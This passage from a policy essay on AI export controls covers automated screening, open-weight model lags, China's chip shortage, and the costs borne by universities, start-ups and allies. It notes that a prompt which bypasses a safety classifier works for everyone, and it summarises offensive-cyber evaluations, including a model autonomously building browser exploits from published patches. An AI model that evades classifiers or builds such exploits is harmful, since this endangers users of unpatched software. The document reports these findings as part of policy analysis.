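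Supporters of automated screening can reply that people make mistakes too, and that critics compare the software with an ideal official. Alotaibi and colleagues measured their models against a single officer and did not check how often a second officer would have agreed. Software is also easier to test for bias. Researchers could change a project's partner from Amsterdam to Riyadh and see that the models' answers changed, but they could hardly run that experiment on a licensing officer, who would remember the first version. Once engineers find a fault in the software, they can correct it for every user at the same time.

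The same uniformity makes an undiscovered fault more dangerous. An exporter who deceives one licensing officer gets one licence, and the next officer may ask better questions. But a prompt that gets past a classifier works for everyone who learns it, until the company notices and retrains the classifier.

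## What controls cost, and whether they keep capabilities from rivals

Export controls harm users who are blocked by mistake, as well as exporters, universities and allied countries. A government has to weigh this harm against the security it gains. That gain is mostly time, because a determined rival will usually build or obtain something equivalent eventually. Researchers can estimate how much time by testing open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, against earlier American models.

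### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up each open model's score on an index of benchmark results and counted the days since a public closed model first scored as high. The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model.

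Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

The lag is also longer for hacking. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, six to seven months behind closed models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks. On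 a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

The most relevant comparison for export policy is with Mythos 5, one of the two models Commerce restricted in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so foreign users would have had a comparable model in less than five months even if Commerce had never lifted its order. A lasting order might have lengthened the wait if, as the White House alleges, Moonshot trains its models on American models' answers.

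A lag in months doesn't measure the size of the gap in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which the earlier Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Still, an attacker who can make ten attempts on a weakly defended network needs only one to succeed.

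All these lags are measured from a model's public release. American developers often test a finished model for months before releasing it, whereas Chinese developers use that time to keep improving theirs, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The American technical lead is therefore probably longer than the measured lag. But security teams outside the laboratories can't use a model until they get access to it, so the measured lag is a better guide to how long they have to prepare.

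### What a few months are worth

A head start is unusually valuable in software security because defenders can remove a flaw permanently. Suppose a bank gets a powerful model in June and criminals get an equivalent in November. The bank has five months to find and fix flaws, and the criminals' model can't exploit the flaws the bank has fixed. If both get the model on the same day, the bank has to find and fix every flaw before the criminals can exploit one.

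The fixes also have to reach users. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. The model built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it needed no human input, and that a victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The researchers ran the tests offline in a sealed environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

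Five months is enough time to update a browser, but not to clear the backlog of known flaws. At the rate open-source projects were fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by late May, the rest would take more than two years, although many of the reports were probably recent. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that further disclosures in October strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He thinks this may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now fixing software.

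Developers can provide some of this time without an export control. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights.

For many other purposes, a delay of a few months matters much less. A group that wants help with a chemical weapon in June can wait until November, when its intended victims will be no better protected. An army that takes years to buy and learn to use new equipment will be little affected by it. A short delay helps most when defenders have specific work to do and can finish a useful part of it in time.

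### China's shortage of chips

Controls on chips have had a much larger measurable effect than the June order. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weaker chips to American export controls and expect the site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 by early 2028.

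A single site could be unrepresentative, but figures for the whole industry are similar. Epoch AI estimates chip production in 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips, which together provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Its main problem this year is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors into the same area. Cody, who thinks controls on models cannot work, accepts that the controls on these machines have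 slowed China.

China does not seem to be nearly as short of buildings and electricity as it is of AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so China has over 40 per cent as much. But Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022 and 72 per cent to the United States, so China has received only about 14 per cent as much. The comparison is rough, because data centres also hold ordinary servers.

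Export controls explain only part of the gap. American companies also spend more on chips, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200. The figures also count chips by location, so they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

China has much less computing power than the United States, but its models are only months behind because its developers have made their training more efficient, rented chips abroad and, in some cases, allegedly copied American models. The shortage probably affects the number of users they can serve and experiments they can run more than the quality of their best model. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions, but has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). Restricting a rival's chips is still useful to a government worried about cyberattacks,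 because the rival can then run fewer copies of a hacking model at once.

### Students and laboratory staff

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, warned in a 2024 Brookings commentary that broad controls could damage American research through the deemed-export rule. He cites figures showing that foreign nationals made up 74 per cent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 per cent in computer and information sciences. If the government controlled a wide range of advanced AI, a university would need licences for most members of a typical research group or have to keep them away from the technology.

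Villasenor thinks separate laboratories for students with the right citizenship would be impractical for most universities. He also thinks they would be bad policy, because many foreign engineering graduates stay in the United States and some found companies that employ hundreds or thousands of people. The harm would therefore last long after the students finished their degrees.

The exemption for fundamental research would help less than expected, because it does not cover a controlled model that a company supplies for the work. But Villasenor's prediction depends on a very broad control, which the government has mostly avoided imposing. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, not to Chinese students at American universities. The order against Anthropic was as broad as he had feared, but it lasted only 18 days.

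AI companies depend on foreigners too. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but they name no source. They also cite a count by the research group MacroPolo, in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They conclude that the June order barred most of the laboratories' engineers from using their own best models.

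That conclusion goes too far, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. If 700 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers were born abroad and 300 of those have become citizens or permanent residents, the rule affects the other 400. Losing them would still slow a project badly, and some might take jobs in another country.

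### Lost sales and foreign reactions

Chip sales provide some of the clearest figures for lost revenue. When BIS began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips and components it could no longer sell. It also reported being unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Nvidia could absorb the loss because its total revenue for the quarter was about $44 billion. A smaller chip designer might not have survived a loss of that size.

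Losses from the June shutdown are harder to estimate. A foreign company that moved its work to another model for three weeks may have moved back in July, split its work between two suppliers, or decided never to rely on Anthropic again. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

European politicians reacted within hours. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis describes how French politicians who agree on little else all took the order as proof that France depended too much on American technology. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the events showed the need for more technological sovereignty.

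Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, and Americans lost access too. In his view, the order named foreigners because export law gave the government no obvious power over Americans using a model at home. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon that loses its security software has the same problem whatever the officials intended. Christakis also warns that European banks and hospitals would be less secure if they gave up such models in protest.

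Two foreign developers, Z.ai and Sakana, used the order to advertise their own models. Z.ai at first gave only subscribers access to GLM-5.2, though, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Digital Applied (2026). Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen within two days of the order. It is unlikely to have planned, adapted and published the model over a weekend, although Graylin and Rosenwasser count the release as a response to the order too.

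The same caution applies to national AI programmes. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, but their developers chose it in 2025, before the United States restricted access to any hosted model. The June order gave other governments a stronger reason to do the same.

Few countries could train a frontier model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the leading models has grown two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. They recommend that smaller countries run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve, share facilities with their neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce the best models. A government that follows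 this advice would still buy American models but would lose less if the United States cut off its access.

Open-weight models can create new risks for the countries that turn to them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. If a foreign company switches to such a model because of an American control, its staff can misuse the model more easily, and no provider monitors what they do.

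### Why developers switched to Chinese models

OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers switch between AI models from many companies. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that American controls may have caused this shift by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

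The figure exaggerates the change in the whole market. The 61 per cent covers only the top models, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier 2 per cent. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The figure is also a share of tokens, not spending. If a developer sends 61 per cent of her tokens to a model that costs $1 per million and the rest to one that costs $10, the cheaper model gets only about 14 per cent of her spending.

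Fear of being cut off cannot explain most of the growth. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figures on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the order against Anthropic, and the growth had begun more than a year earlier. The Chinese share was still below 2 per cent after chip controls had been in force for two years, so the controls cannot have had a quick effect on users either.

Price and quality fit the timing better. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, soon after the low point, and was only 130 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. A developer with thousands of routine tasks therefore has a reason to choose the cheaper model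 regardless of export controls.

Moonshot's prices follow the same pattern. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch and scored 55 on a widely used index, against 58 for Opus (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to Interconnects, many people still pay for the most capable closed model but switch once an open one can do a particular job.

The controls may still have contributed indirectly. A company with few chips has a strong reason to design models that need less computing power, and such models are cheaper to run. But Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other, and any cloud company can host an open-weight model and undercut its developer's price. Researchers could isolate the effect of the June order by checking whether, after 12 June, foreign customers left American models faster than American customers did. Graylin and Rosenwasser's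 figures don't separate the two groups.

### Who bears the costs

Two controls that keep a model from the same rival can impose very different costs on everyone else:

| | Fixed boundary | Case-by-case review | Automated screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Bear most of the cost of a compute threshold | Can afford lawyers, but one order can stop a major product | Can spread the cost over many customers |
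| Start-ups | Usually fall below a compute threshold | May run short of money while they wait | May find the software too expensive to build |
| Universities | Rarely train models large enough to need a licence | May need a licence for each foreign researcher | Can keep foreign students, but unusual research triggers false alarms |
| Allies | Know in advance whether they qualify | Can lose access overnight | Keep access if they accept an American company's checks |

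Of the three approaches, a compute threshold burdens small organisations least, because very few of them train models with 10²⁶ operations. Limits on chips burden them more if they are in a restricted country, as Portuguese start-ups would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Case-by-case review costs small companies more because they can't wait as long for a decision. BIS took an average of 62 days in 2025. In that time, a start-up that spends $1 million a month would spend about $2 million, while a large company would probably have other products to sell. But a large company has more to lose from a single order. While Fable was unavailable, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, which Cody regards as an unfair advantage.

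Much of the cost of automated screening is the same however many customers a company has. If a screening system costs $5 million a year, that is 5 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $500 per user for one with 10,000. Start-ups could buy screening from a larger company, as many already buy payment processing, but they would then depend on a supplier that might also be a competitor. Screening would also hinder researchers in sensitive fields, as it did biologists when Fable 5 came out.

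Some of these burdens fall on allied countries, which have no vote on the policy. The guarantees of access that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would help them, but only some kinds of control allow such guarantees. The United States could promise Canada an exemption from a published threshold, or access for every Canadian who passes an agreed identity check, but under case-by-case decisions it could hardly promise how a future official would judge the next model.
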